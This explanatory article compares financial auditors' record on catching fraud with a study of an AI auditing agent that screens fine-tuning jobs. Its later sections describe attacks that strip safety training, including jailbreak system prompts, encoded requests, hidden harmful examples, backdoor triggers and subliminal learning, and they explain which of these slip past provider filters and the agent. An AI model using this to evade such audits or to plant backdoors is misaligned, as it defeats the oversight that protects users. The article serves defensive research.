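# Why financial auditors miss deliberate misstatement, and what that predicts for AI agents that audit fine-tuning jobs

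## What a financial audit and a fine-tuning audit each examine

In a financial audit, an independent accounting firm examines a company's financial statements and publishes its opinion of them. The statements show what the company owns, owes, earned and spent. Investors and lenders act on these figures and mostly have no way to check them. For more than 90 years, US federal law has required listed companies to publish audited statements, according to the *Investor Bulletin* (2025) of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB oversees those audits and writes the rules for them.

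Fine-tuning audits are much newer than financial audits. Some companies that own large language models sell fine-tuning, in which they train an existing model further on examples the customer supplies. Most customers want a model that suits their business, but a few may want to remove the model's safety training so that it helps with requests the original would refuse. In a fine-tuning audit, an investigator examines a single fine-tuning job and judges whether the resulting model is dangerous. The investigator can be an auditing agent, which is another language model with tools for reading the data and querying the fine-tuned model.

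Financial auditors and auditing agents both look for things that someone may have hidden on purpose. Researchers have spent decades studying how often financial auditors miss them and why, but auditing agents have only a short record. The research on financial auditors can predict what agents will miss only where the same causes apply, which depends on who prepares the material and who could have altered it before the auditor sees it.

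### The accounts, the auditor and the opinion

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an auditor examines them. *All About Auditors* (2002), a guide for investors from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the auditor as an independent certified public accountant. For listed companies, the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78j–1* requires a committee of the company's board to appoint the auditor, set the fee and oversee the work. Committee members may not accept fees from the company except for their board service, but the company still pays for the audit.

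Most audits end in an unqualified, or "clean", opinion. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, an auditor who gives one declares that the statements "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position and results. "Material" means large or important enough to change a reader's decision. The auditor must also write that the statements are the managers' responsibility, and that the audit involved examining evidence "on a test basis", meaning a selection of it. An auditor who cannot give an unqualified opinion issues a qualified opinion (fair except for a stated matter), an adverse opinion (not fair) or a disclaimer (no opinion).

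An auditor who gives a clean opinion has reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the financial statements as a whole contain no material misstatement. The auditor does not certify in that opinion that the managers are honest.

### Error and fraud

A misstatement is fraud if someone made it deliberately and an error otherwise. The PCAOB's *AS 2401* and the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), the equivalent from the board whose standards most other countries use, both make this distinction. The ledger looks the same whether a clerk booked a January sale in December by mistake, which is an error, or a manager did it to reach an annual target, which is fraud. Auditors are concerned with deliberate acts that make the financial statements materially wrong, and they leave it to the courts to decide whether anyone broke the law. These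 acts are either false reporting or theft that the books conceal.

Intent matters even when the ledgers look identical, because someone who misstates deliberately can also tamper with the evidence an auditor would check. A clerk who makes a mistake leaves the delivery note, with its January date, in the file, but a manager who cheats can alter the note, give the auditor a false explanation, and recruit a colleague or even a customer to repeat it. The PCAOB therefore warns that procedures that work well on errors may fail on fraud. The IAASB accepts that the risk of missing fraud is higher than the risk of missing error, and higher still when managers commit the fraud, because they can override the company's safeguards.

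Standard-setters are now asking auditors to do more about fraud without changing that boundary. The IAASB's revised standard applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) has approved a new fraud standard for US audits outside the PCAOB's remit, such as those of private companies, which applies to periods ending on or after 15 December 2028. The AICPA's *New Auditing Standard Clarifies and Enhances CPAs’ Responsibilities Relating to Fraud* (2026) explains that the definition of fraud and the goal of reasonable assurance are unchanged.

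### The audit risk model

Auditors plan their work around a small piece of arithmetic. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives the wrong opinion on statements that are materially misstated, and the usual formula is

$$\text{audit risk} = \text{inherent risk} \times \text{control risk} \times \text{detection risk}$$

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines the three risks. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to material misstatement before anyone considers the company's safeguards. Control risk is the risk that those safeguards, such as a second signature on every payment, fail to prevent or catch the misstatement in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures then miss it. Detection risk equals one minus the detection rate, and it is the only one of the three that the auditor sets, by doing more or better work. The audit-software vendor Fieldguide notes that people teach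 audit risk as the product of the three, but the PCAOB says only that it is "a function of" them.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Take 1,000 similar companies and one item, their reported sales. Say inherent risk is 50%, so that without safeguards 500 companies would report a materially wrong figure. Control risk is 40%, so the safeguards stop 300 of these and 200 get through to the auditor. The auditor wants an audit risk of 2%, or 20 wrong opinions in the thousand. Missing 20 out of 200 means a detection risk of 10%, and the auditor plans enough work to reach it:

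$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.02$$

If the safeguards catch nothing, all 500 misstatements reach the auditor. To keep overall risk at 2%, the auditor must then reduce detection risk to 4% by testing more.

Now suppose the misstatements are frauds by senior managers. The safeguards looked sound when the auditor tested them, so the plan still assumes a control risk of 40%. But these managers override the safeguards, so control risk is actually 100%, and audit risk rises from 2% to 5%. The managers also forge the documents that the auditor examines, so procedures that would miss 10% of honest mistakes miss, say, 40% of these frauds. Audit risk is now 0.5 × 1 × 0.4, or 20%, ten times what the auditor planned for, and nothing in the audit file shows it. Multiplying the factors encourages auditors to estimate each one separately. That is tolerable for honest mistakes but not for fraud, because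 one person can raise two of the factors at once.

### Which evidence counts for more

Audit evidence varies in reliability. Under the general rules in the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, evidence is more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company rather than inside it, when the auditor obtains it directly rather than through someone else, and when it is an original rather than a copy. The PCAOB does not turn these rules into a numbered scale, but they give a rough order. That order is easiest to see by comparing the evidence that could settle a single claim, such as a company's report that it has 40 million dollars in a bank account.

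The auditor can question the finance director. This is called inquiry, and the answer is a management representation, the least reliable kind of audit evidence. PCAOB rules do not let an auditor base a conclusion on inquiry of company staff alone. However, *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a 2022 statement from the SEC's accounting staff, lists audits in which inspectors found that inquiry was the only response to a risk of fraud.

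The company's own ledger is a little better, particularly if the company controls who can change it. A bank statement is better still because the bank wrote it, but a finance director who forwards it as a file could have edited it first. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the PCAOB (2025) requires auditors of US listed companies to find out how the company received and handled such files, and to test either the files for changes or the company's controls over them.

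Auditors can also recalculate the interest themselves, repeat the company's reconciliation of its books to the bank's, or watch the company count the goods in its warehouse. These checks give strong evidence of what they test directly, but recalculating interest on a false balance shows only that the arithmetic is correct.

Confirmation, in which the bank writes to the auditor directly, ranks highest. The current US standard requires auditors to confirm cash that third parties hold, or else look it up themselves in an outside source's records (Federal Register, 2023). The PCAOB's *AS 2310* warns that the party who replies may have reasons to mislead, and a third party colluding with the managers can send a false confirmation. The ranking still makes sense, and most of it follows the principle that evidence is worth more when the suspected party had less chance to touch it before the auditor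 saw it.

### How a fine-tuning service works

OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a typical service. The customer, or developer, writes a file of example prompts, each with the answer the model should give. Ten examples are enough to start a job. The developer uploads the file and chooses an OpenAI model to train. OpenAI trains it on the examples, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer uses the trained model through OpenAI's interface and never handles the weights.

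The provider is the company that owns the model and runs the training. When a fine-tuning job finishes, the provider has the dataset the developer supplied, the original model, and the fine-tuned model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave their auditing agent access to all three.

Providers have good reason to audit a fine-tuned model before releasing it, because a little fine-tuning can undo safety training. A policy brief on early fine-tuning services from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that researchers broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples and less than 20 cents. They also found that customers can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. Harmful fine-tuning can therefore be accidental or deliberate, just as a financial misstatement can be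 an error or fraud. A provider will want to block a model that explains how to build a weapon in either case, because the model is dangerous whatever its developer intended. Intent matters mainly because a hostile developer, like a dishonest manager, will hide the evidence.

Providers already run automatic checks. OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocks it if too many answers fail in any one category. Microsoft, as of March 2025, screened the training data and then tested the finished model. The auditing agent is meant to catch what these checks miss, including datasets in which every example looks innocent and models that behave well in standard tests and badly only when prompted in a particular way.

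The audit risk model fits this arrangement quite well. Inherent risk is the chance that a job is harmful, control risk is the chance that the automatic checks let it through, and detection risk is the chance that the agent then misses it. One large difference is that a company's safeguards belong to the people under suspicion, who can override them, whereas the safeguards on fine-tuning belong to the provider, so a developer can try to evade them but cannot switch them off.

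OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service it opened in August 2023, on which it once counted thousands of organisations and hundreds of thousands of fine-tuned models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of products it is retiring, the company closed the service to new organisations in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

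### Who ran the training

The audits discussed so far are provider-run, meaning that the provider that did the training also does the audit. Egler and colleagues studied only this kind. The provider knows that the dataset is complete because it trained on that file. It also knows which model the job started from, so it can compare that model's answer to a question with the fine-tuned model's answer and attribute any new behaviour to the job. Because it owns the weights, it has white-box access, which lets it examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

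An outside auditor may have no first-hand evidence of the training. Suppose a software firm downloads a model whose weights are public, trains it on its own machines and offers the result to a hospital, which asks an independent auditor whether the model is safe. The firm ran the training, so it supplies the evidence. The dataset may lack the examples that matter, and the model the auditor tests may not be the one the hospital will receive. In accounting terms, the auditor is relying on documents from the company under audit, and would need something like the PCAOB's tests for completeness and alteration before trusting them. The auditor could try reperformance, by training the original model on the supplied dataset and comparing the outcome, but that would require a second training run.

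| | Financial audit | Provider-run audit | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the thing under examination | The company's managers | The developer writes the dataset; the provider trains the model | The developer does both |
| Who holds the evidence | Mostly the company; banks and customers hold some | The provider | The developer |
| Clean version for comparison | None | The original model | The original model, if the developer names it truthfully |
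| Who engages the auditor | A committee of the company's board | The provider | The developer, a buyer or a regulator |
| Who relies on the verdict | Investors and lenders | The provider, and anyone whom the model could harm | Buyers, regulators and the public |

In all three columns, the subject may be dishonest, other people will act on the verdict, and effort is limited, though in different ways. An accountant samples transactions because a large company has too many to check every one. An auditing agent could have a whole dataset read, but it cannot ask a model every possible question, so it can only sample the model's behaviour.

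Financial accounts describe events that happened elsewhere, such as in warehouses and bank vaults, and the description can be false. A training dataset is what causes the change in the model, and in a provider-run audit the auditor has the dataset itself rather than a description that could be forged. But the auditor can't yet see all of its effects. A financial audit covers a year that is already over, while a fine-tuning auditor has to predict how the model will answer future users. One of them may be the developer, who knows exactly what to ask.

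## How often financial auditors catch fraud, and how anyone knows

Auditors' detection rate is the number of frauds they catch divided by the number that exist. Nobody knows how many exist, because a successful fraud leaves accounts that look normal. Someone testing an auditing agent can avoid this problem by training some models on harmful data, mixing them with harmless ones and counting how many the agent flags. Researchers have tested individual auditors in a similar way, with invented cases, but nobody can plant a few hundred real frauds in listed companies and count how many the auditors catch.

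Most published figures therefore use a different denominator, the number of frauds that came to light. Suppose 30 frauds become public and auditors exposed three of them. Auditors then account for 10% of discoveries. If there were 40 frauds in all, the auditors' detection rate was 7.5%, and if there were 300 it was 1%. The public record looks the same either way. Getting from the auditor's share of discoveries to the detection rate takes one more number, the chance that anyone at all discovers a given fraud:

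$$\Pr(\text{auditor exposes it} \mid \text{fraud}) = \Pr(\text{auditor exposes it} \mid \text{discovered}) \times \Pr(\text{discovered} \mid \text{fraud})$$

Researchers only need to count cases to work out what share of discovered frauds were found by auditors. The chance that a fraud is discovered at all is much harder to estimate, and some of the best evidence on it comes from the sudden collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen.

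### What fraud investigators report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys investigators every two years about frauds that people commit against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of them, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal auditors, who work for the organisation itself, found 15%, and managers reviewing their own departments found 13%. Although 83% of the victims had external audits of their financial statements, external auditors found 2% of the frauds, fewer than the 4% found by accident.

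The survey includes only frauds that someone noticed, so it cannot show that external auditors miss 98% of all fraud. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and a case counted only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who did it. Because of the unnoticed frauds alone, the external auditors' true detection rate could be well below 2%.

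Other features of the survey make auditors look worse than they are. External auditors don't set out to find most of these frauds. About 90% of the cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, and only 6% involved false financial statements (a case can involve both). The median loss was $104,000, which is rarely material in a large company's accounts, so an auditor can miss it and still give a correct opinion.

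ACFE also records only how each fraud first came to light. If an employee reports a thief in March, the data don't show whether the external auditor would have caught the thief the following January. The mix of respondents may also affect the figures. Internal auditors made up 22% of respondents and external auditors 2%, and people probably hear most about the frauds their own colleagues uncover.

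Audits could also reduce fraud by deterring it. Defrauded organisations with external audits had a median loss of $100,000, against $150,000 for those without, and the frauds lasted 12 months instead of 15. But victims with 100 or more employees were much more likely than smaller ones to have an external audit, and more likely to have each of the other safeguards that ACFE asked about, so the audits may explain little of the difference. The survey is good evidence of how employers discover theft by staff, but a sample of large companies is better evidence about false accounts at such companies.

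### Who exposed the large frauds of 1996 to 2004

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, built a sample from class-action lawsuits, in which shareholders sue a company together, against US companies with more than $750 million in assets. Law firms file these suits almost automatically when a large company's share price drops on bad news, so few big frauds that become public escape one. Suits without merit are a harder problem, so the researchers removed those that courts dismissed, those that settled for less than $3 million and a few other kinds, which left 216 cases.

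These are alleged frauds, and some of the 216 may have been gross negligence or honest mistakes. Companies nearly always settle such suits without admitting anything, partly because their directors' insurance does not pay out if a court finds fraud.

To identify who exposed each fraud, the researchers read about 800 news articles per case and credited whoever started the events that led to its exposure. For the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. Share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the dates they chose, which suggests that the dates were mostly right.

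The company's managers or board revealed the problem in 64 of the 216 cases, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The other 152 cases divide as follows.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% |
| News media | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% |
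| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 3.3% |

Auditors exposed 16 frauds, which is 10.5% of the 152 and 7.4% of the full 216. Weighting each case by the resulting fines and settlements slightly lowers the auditors' share and greatly raises the media's, to almost a quarter of the total, because journalists go after the biggest stories.

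Many of these frauds had little to do with bookkeeping. The auction house Sotheby's is in the sample because it did not tell shareholders that much of its revenue came from fixing prices with its rival Christie's. The sales were real and correctly recorded, so an auditor could check every entry and find nothing wrong. Auditors did better on frauds that forced a company to restate (correct and reissue) its accounts. Percentages reported by Dyck and colleagues imply that, among the 152 cases, auditors exposed roughly one in six of those that led to restatements and about one in thirty of the rest.

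Auditors' share of fraud discoveries also rose, from 6% before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on audits after Enron, to 24% afterwards. Several reforms came at almost the same time, and the researchers could not separate their effects. A larger share also doesn't necessarily mean a higher detection rate, since auditors' share would grow if employees and analysts found less fraud.

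*Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010) studied 347 companies that the SEC accused of accounting fraud in actions published between 1998 and 2007. Virtually all of them had a clean audit opinion on their last set of false accounts. The result would be close to this however good auditors were, because the sample contains almost no audits that worked. If an auditor refuses to sign and the managers back down, there are no false accounts for the SEC to pursue.

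Beasley and colleagues made one comparison that avoids this problem. The largest accounting firms audited 79% of the fraudulent companies and 83% of similar companies with no known fraud, so having one of these firms as auditor was at best a weak sign that a company's accounts were honest.

### The Arthur Andersen experiment

To estimate how many frauds go undetected, researchers need a group of companies that suddenly come under much closer inspection than the rest. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used Arthur Andersen's former clients as that group.

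In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of large US listed companies, including Enron. When Enron's accounts were exposed as false that autumn, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion and had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reason to check the accounts carefully before signing off on them. Journalists, short sellers and the companies' own directors were also scrutinising the companies more closely.

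The argument begins with the definition of conditional probability. Write $F$ for the event that a company commits fraud. Then

$$\Pr(F) = \frac{\Pr(F \text{ and caught})}{\Pr(\text{caught} \mid F)}$$

The numerator is the share of companies that commit fraud and get caught, which researchers can count. The denominator is the chance that a fraud comes to light, whoever finds it. It is unknown, and without it nobody can work out how common fraud is. But the equation holds separately for Andersen's former clients ($A$) and for other companies ($N$). Rearranging each version and dividing one by the other gives

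$$\frac{\Pr(\text{caught} \mid F, N)\,\Pr(F \mid N)}{\Pr(\text{caught} \mid F, A)\,\Pr(F \mid A)} = \frac{\Pr(F \text{ and caught} \mid N)}{\Pr(F \text{ and caught} \mid A)}$$

Everything on the right can be counted. Two assumptions simplify the left. If fraud was equally common in both groups, $\Pr(F \mid N)$ and $\Pr(F \mid A)$ cancel. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients, $\Pr(\text{caught} \mid F, A)$ equals 1. This leaves

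$$\Pr(\text{caught} \mid F, N) = \frac{\Pr(F \text{ and caught} \mid N)}{\Pr(F \text{ and caught} \mid A)}$$

The chance of discovering a fraud under ordinary scrutiny is the rate of exposed fraud at ordinary companies divided by the rate at companies under intense scrutiny. If fraud is exposed at 2% of ordinary companies and 6% of closely inspected ones, ordinary scrutiny finds a third of the fraud.

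Dyck and colleagues counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody committing these frauds could have known that the scrutiny was coming, so it cannot have deterred them. The sample had 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. The researchers compared the two groups on four measures of misconduct. The case counts below follow from the totals and ratios they report.

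| Measure | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Estimated chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements, leaving out clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| All securities fraud in class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

The assumption of full exposure is most believable for bookkeeping problems, because a worried new auditor would look for those. Price-fixing could easily stay hidden after the change of auditor. The researchers therefore based their best estimate on the auditor-exposed frauds and the restatements together. They estimate that the share of frauds that come to light is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, so about two frauds in three are never exposed.

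They then used this figure to estimate how common fraud is. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later became public. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives about 10%, with an interval from 7% to 14%. This calculation applies a rate measured on accounting problems to securities fraud of every kind. Using the class-action measure's own rate of 0.47 would give about 7%.

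### Whether 0.33 is too high or too low

Dyck and colleagues present 0.33 as an upper bound, because the most obvious flaws in the experiment all make the estimate too large. The scrutiny of Andersen's former clients can't have exposed every fraud. If it exposed 80% of them, the true chance of discovery elsewhere was 0.8 × 0.33, or about 0.26. By one estimate they cite, a quarter of those clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm, so they did not get a fresh review. Enron also put other companies' auditors on alert, so the comparison group got more scrutiny than usual.

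An error in the other assumption could make 0.33 too small. If Andersen's clients had been more fraudulent to begin with, more frauds would have surfaced among them even without extra scrutiny. This worry is reasonable because Dyck and colleagues themselves cited evidence in their 2009 paper that the quality of Andersen's audits had declined before Enron.

The later paper tests in several ways whether Andersen's clients differed from other companies. Between 1998 and 2000, they were no more likely than others to be in the middle of a fraud that later came out. This is limited evidence, because a lax auditor with dishonest clients could have as many known frauds as a strict auditor with honest ones. Two statistical scores are more useful because they estimate the likelihood of manipulation from patterns in the accounts, whether or not anyone caught it. Andersen's clients looked no worse on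 those scores. The paper also repeats the experiment on frauds discovered from 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, and finds no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The gap should have lasted if Andersen's clients had been in businesses more prone to fraud.

These frauds are also only alleged, and suspicion can lead to unfounded allegations as well as expose real fraud. A nervous new auditor might insist on restating a figure that was merely debatable, and a company under suspicion might pay to settle a weak lawsuit. Either would add cases that were not frauds to the Andersen group and push the estimate down. So 0.33 is an upper bound only if an allegation meant the same thing in both groups, which the paper cannot fully establish.

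The four measures are not equally reliable. The 0.29 for auditor-exposed fraud is based on 21 cases. It rose to 0.59 when the researchers left out communications and transport companies, and they could no longer distinguish it statistically from 1, the value that would mean no undiscovered fraud. The figure for restatements stayed between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region they left out, and it was 0.42 in a separate sample of smaller companies. The claim that most misreporting goes undiscovered therefore depends mainly on restatements, which need not involve intent to deceive.

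Estimates have also changed over time and differ between methods. An August 2014 draft with the same title (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014) put the share of frauds that come to light at a quarter and estimated that one large company in seven was committing fraud. One statistical model of managers' behaviour, by Anastasia Zakolyukina in 2018, puts the chance of discovery at only 6%, though for a broader category that includes milder bending of accounting rules. Most of the other studies that Dyck and colleagues review, which include a survey of finance directors, put the share of companies misreporting or committing fraud at 10% to 18%. None of these estimates can be checked against a complete list of actual frauds. It is fairly safe to conclude from this literature that most frauds go undiscovered, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as exact as one third for the share discovered.

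### The auditor's own detection rate

The estimate of 0.33 is the chance that anyone exposes a fraud, including journalists, short sellers and disgruntled employees. The 0.29 for auditor-exposed frauds is the ratio of two rates. Auditors exposed fraud at 0.6% of ordinary companies and at 2.0% of former Andersen clients. This ratio would be the auditors' own detection rate only if they had exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, but they exposed seven of the 15 frauds in that group under the class-action measure.

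By the same counts, at least 4.2% of former Andersen clients had a securities fraud under way. Auditors exposed fraud at 0.6% of the other companies, so if fraud was equally common there, they exposed at most about 14% of the frauds. With only 15 cases in one group and 14 in the other, the true upper limit could easily be half or twice that.

Multiplying the auditor's share of discoveries by the overall chance of discovery gives lower figures. Auditors exposed 7.4% of the known frauds in the 2009 study, so if a third of all frauds are discovered, auditors expose about 2.5% of the total. The 2023 paper also credits auditors when they qualified their opinion and the company or an analyst then revealed the fraud. By that count, 0.8% of large companies a year were committing a fraud that an auditor would help expose, out of the 10% committing fraud of any kind, so the auditor's rate is about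 8%.

| Calculation | Share of securities frauds that auditors exposed |
|---|---|
| 2009 share of discoveries × 0.33 | about 2.5% |
| 2023 yearly rates, counting qualified opinions | about 8% |
| Ceiling from the Andersen counts | about 14% |

The denominator in all three rows includes frauds like the one at Sotheby's, which an audit of the accounts would be unlikely to find. Limiting the first calculation to restatement cases gives a rate of about 4%. The figures also cover the whole life of a fraud, so the chance that any single audit exposes it is lower. The median fraud in Beasley and colleagues' sample lasted 24 months, long enough for two annual audits. The figures describe large US companies around the turn of the century, mostly before Sarbanes-Oxley. If the jump in auditors' share of discoveries after 2002 reflected better auditing and lasted, today's rate is higher, but nobody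 has repeated the Andersen experiment on recent audits, because no other large accounting firm has collapsed in the same way.

Public records also leave out an unknown number of successes. Suppose an auditor finds in February that the managers have booked false sales, and the managers remove them before the accounts come out in March. The audit has worked, but it produces no lawsuit, restatement or news story. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that their sample omits frauds caught this early. The figures in the table are consistent with auditors quietly stopping a large share of attempted frauds or hardly any, so the evidence doesn't support any estimate of that share. It does support saying that auditors publicly expose a small minority of the large frauds that get into published accounts, probably fewer than one in ten.

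The Andersen counts suggest that ordinary auditors miss so much fraud partly because they have little reason to suspect it. Auditors exposed fraud about three times as often at companies they had been given reason to suspect, even though the businesses were similar and the frauds had begun before anyone expected the extra attention. The restatement figures show the same threefold gap across many more cases. Some of the difference may come from having a new auditor, and some from other people's tips. Even so, many of the frauds that ordinary audits missed must have left evidence that a more suspicious auditor could find.

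## How well an auditing agent detects harmful fine-tuning

The auditing agent that Egler and colleagues tested in October 2025 is prompted to look for risks that fine-tuning introduced, so it treats every job as suspect, unlike an ordinary financial auditor. With its best set of tools, the agent flagged 56.2% of harmful jobs at a false positive rate of 1%. That detection rate is far higher than that of financial auditors, who publicly expose probably fewer than one in ten of the large frauds in published accounts. But the two figures come from very different kinds of evidence, and the agent's is based on only 13 fine-tuned models.

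### How the agent investigates a job

The agent is Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, with a prompt and a set of tools but no special training. The prompt asks it to form hypotheses about what the fine-tuning did, test them, and finish with a risk score from 0 to 10. The prompt doesn't mention any particular kind of attack, because the researchers wanted the agent to cope with new ones. The agent decides which tools to use, in what order and how often.

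The auditing agent can read the training data only one example at a time. An audit with just the reading and questioning tools lasted about 24 turns, so the agent saw only a small part of any large dataset. If 1% of the examples are harmful and the agent reads 20 at random, the chance that it sees a harmful one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

A summary tool covers the rest. It splits the whole dataset into chunks of 100 examples. Claude 3 Haiku, an older, smaller and weaker model than the agent, reads each chunk and copies out anything suspicious. Haiku then condenses these notes into a summary for the agent.

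The agent can also ask the original model and the fine-tuned model the same question and compare their answers. It writes both the question and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Each exchange is a single question and answer, so the agent can't ask a model follow-up questions.

A benchmark tool sends a model 330 harmful requests, has another model judge the answers, and reports how many of the answers were harmful. The agent can run this benchmark unchanged or adapt it to what the training data suggests, for example by adding a phrase that looks like a trigger. The agent can also write and run code, which it mostly uses to encode questions and decode answers.

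One audit shows why adapting the benchmark matters. The agent noticed an odd system prompt in the training data and ran the benchmark with it. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 84% of the requests, compared with 10% under an ordinary system prompt. The original model gave none even with the odd prompt, so the harmful behavior came from the fine-tuning and depended mostly on that prompt.

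None of these tools uses the provider's white-box access, so the agent judges a model only by its training data and its answers.

The prompt defines a score of 9 or 10 as critical risk, 7 or 8 as high, and 0 to 2 as minimal. The researchers set a cut-off and counted every job that scored at or above it as flagged. A higher cut-off reduces false positives but increases the number of harmful jobs missed.

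### The 13 test models

Egler and colleagues built eight harmful models by repeating published attacks, which fall into six general classes:

- **Prompt-based jailbreaks** (two models): the model drops its safeguards when it receives a certain system prompt.
- **Covert encoded attacks** (two models): the model answers harmful requests if the user writes them in a code it has learned.
- **Needle in a haystack** (one model): a few harmful examples sit in a large innocent dataset.
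- **Emergent misalignment** (one model): training on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in other areas too.
- **Backdoor** (one model): the model misbehaves only when a trigger phrase appears.
- **Subliminal learning** (one model): the model picks up bad behaviour from data that has no visible connection to it.

The researchers trained all eight through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and all got past its defences. OpenAI's content filter flagged nothing in most of the datasets. Many of the models also looked fairly safe on the plain benchmark. Before including a model, the researchers checked that it gave harmful answers to someone who knew how to prompt it.

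Automatic checks would let these jobs through, so the test measures detection risk. At a detection rate of 56.2%, that risk is about 44%.

The five benign models were also meant to be difficult to audit. Two were trained on general collections of instructions and answers, and the other three on questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching, respectively. The researchers audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign models per set.

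### What each tool added

The table gives the detection rate for nine sets of tools at three false positive rates. The last column, usually called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a harmful fine-tuning job scores higher than a randomly chosen audit of a benign one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tools | Detected at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
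|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questioning the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Reading examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Reading, questioning | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Reading, questioning, plain benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Reading, questioning, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Reading, questioning, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
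| Reading, questioning, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these plus running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Questioning the models was almost useless by itself, because an agent that hasn't seen the training data doesn't know what to ask. A model that has a backdoor or misbehaves only in code answers ordinary questions normally. Reading training examples gave the agent something to test, and an agent that only read examples caught 23.1% of harmful jobs.

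Adding more tools did not always help. An agent that could both read and question did slightly worse than one that could only read. The extra tools raised the scores of harmful jobs but also of some benign ones, because the agent sometimes found real weaknesses in models that nobody had meant to harm.

The strangest result is the 4.2% detection rate in the second-to-last row. The ability to run code seems to have made little difference, even though detection was 56.2% when it was added to that set. Both sets have an AUROC of 0.811, and their detection rates at 5% false positives were 59.5% and 60.1%. The gap came from a handful of benign audits with very high scores. Without code, no harmful audit scored higher than the highest benign one, so detection at 0% false positives was zero.

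The headline detection rate is just as sensitive to a single benign audit's score. With all tools, a cut-off of 9 gave the 1% false positive rate. The reported percentages imply that 10 of the 160 harmful audits scored 10, and that 80 harmful audits and one benign audit scored 9. If a second benign audit had scored 9, the false positive rate at that cut-off would have been 2%. A provider that insisted on 1% would then have had to raise the cut-off to 10, where the agent caught only 6.2% of harmful jobs.

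AUROC is a steadier measure because it uses every audit rather than the few highest benign scores. It was between 0.79 and 0.87 for every set of tools that included reading the dataset, and 0.56 and 0.76 for the two sets that did not. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent needs the training data, but much weaker evidence about which larger set of tools is best.

### The attacks it caught least

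With all tools and a cut-off score of 9, the agent flagged each of the eight harmful models at least once in 20 tries. It did worst on subliminal learning, where the training data contains nothing for it to follow up. In one audit of that model, the agent ran the benchmark and found that the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 4.33% of the time and the original model 5.33%. It still gave the fine-tuned model a score of 6, partly for weaknesses that it said the original model shared. When the agent flagged this model, it was often because unusual wording in the training prompts made it suspect a jailbreak.

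The agent also had trouble detecting the covert encoded attacks, particularly the one with the more elaborate code, which it had to follow over longer passages of text. But it caught both at least some of the time by working out each code from the training examples and then writing harmful requests in it. It mostly missed the needle-in-a-haystack attack until it had the summary tool, as expected from the 18% calculation.

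The backdoored model received some of the highest average scores. Egler and colleagues think this is because Sonnet 4's training data probably included descriptions of such "sleeper agents". If so, part of the agent's success comes from recognising attacks that researchers have already written about, and the agent would do worse on a new attack.

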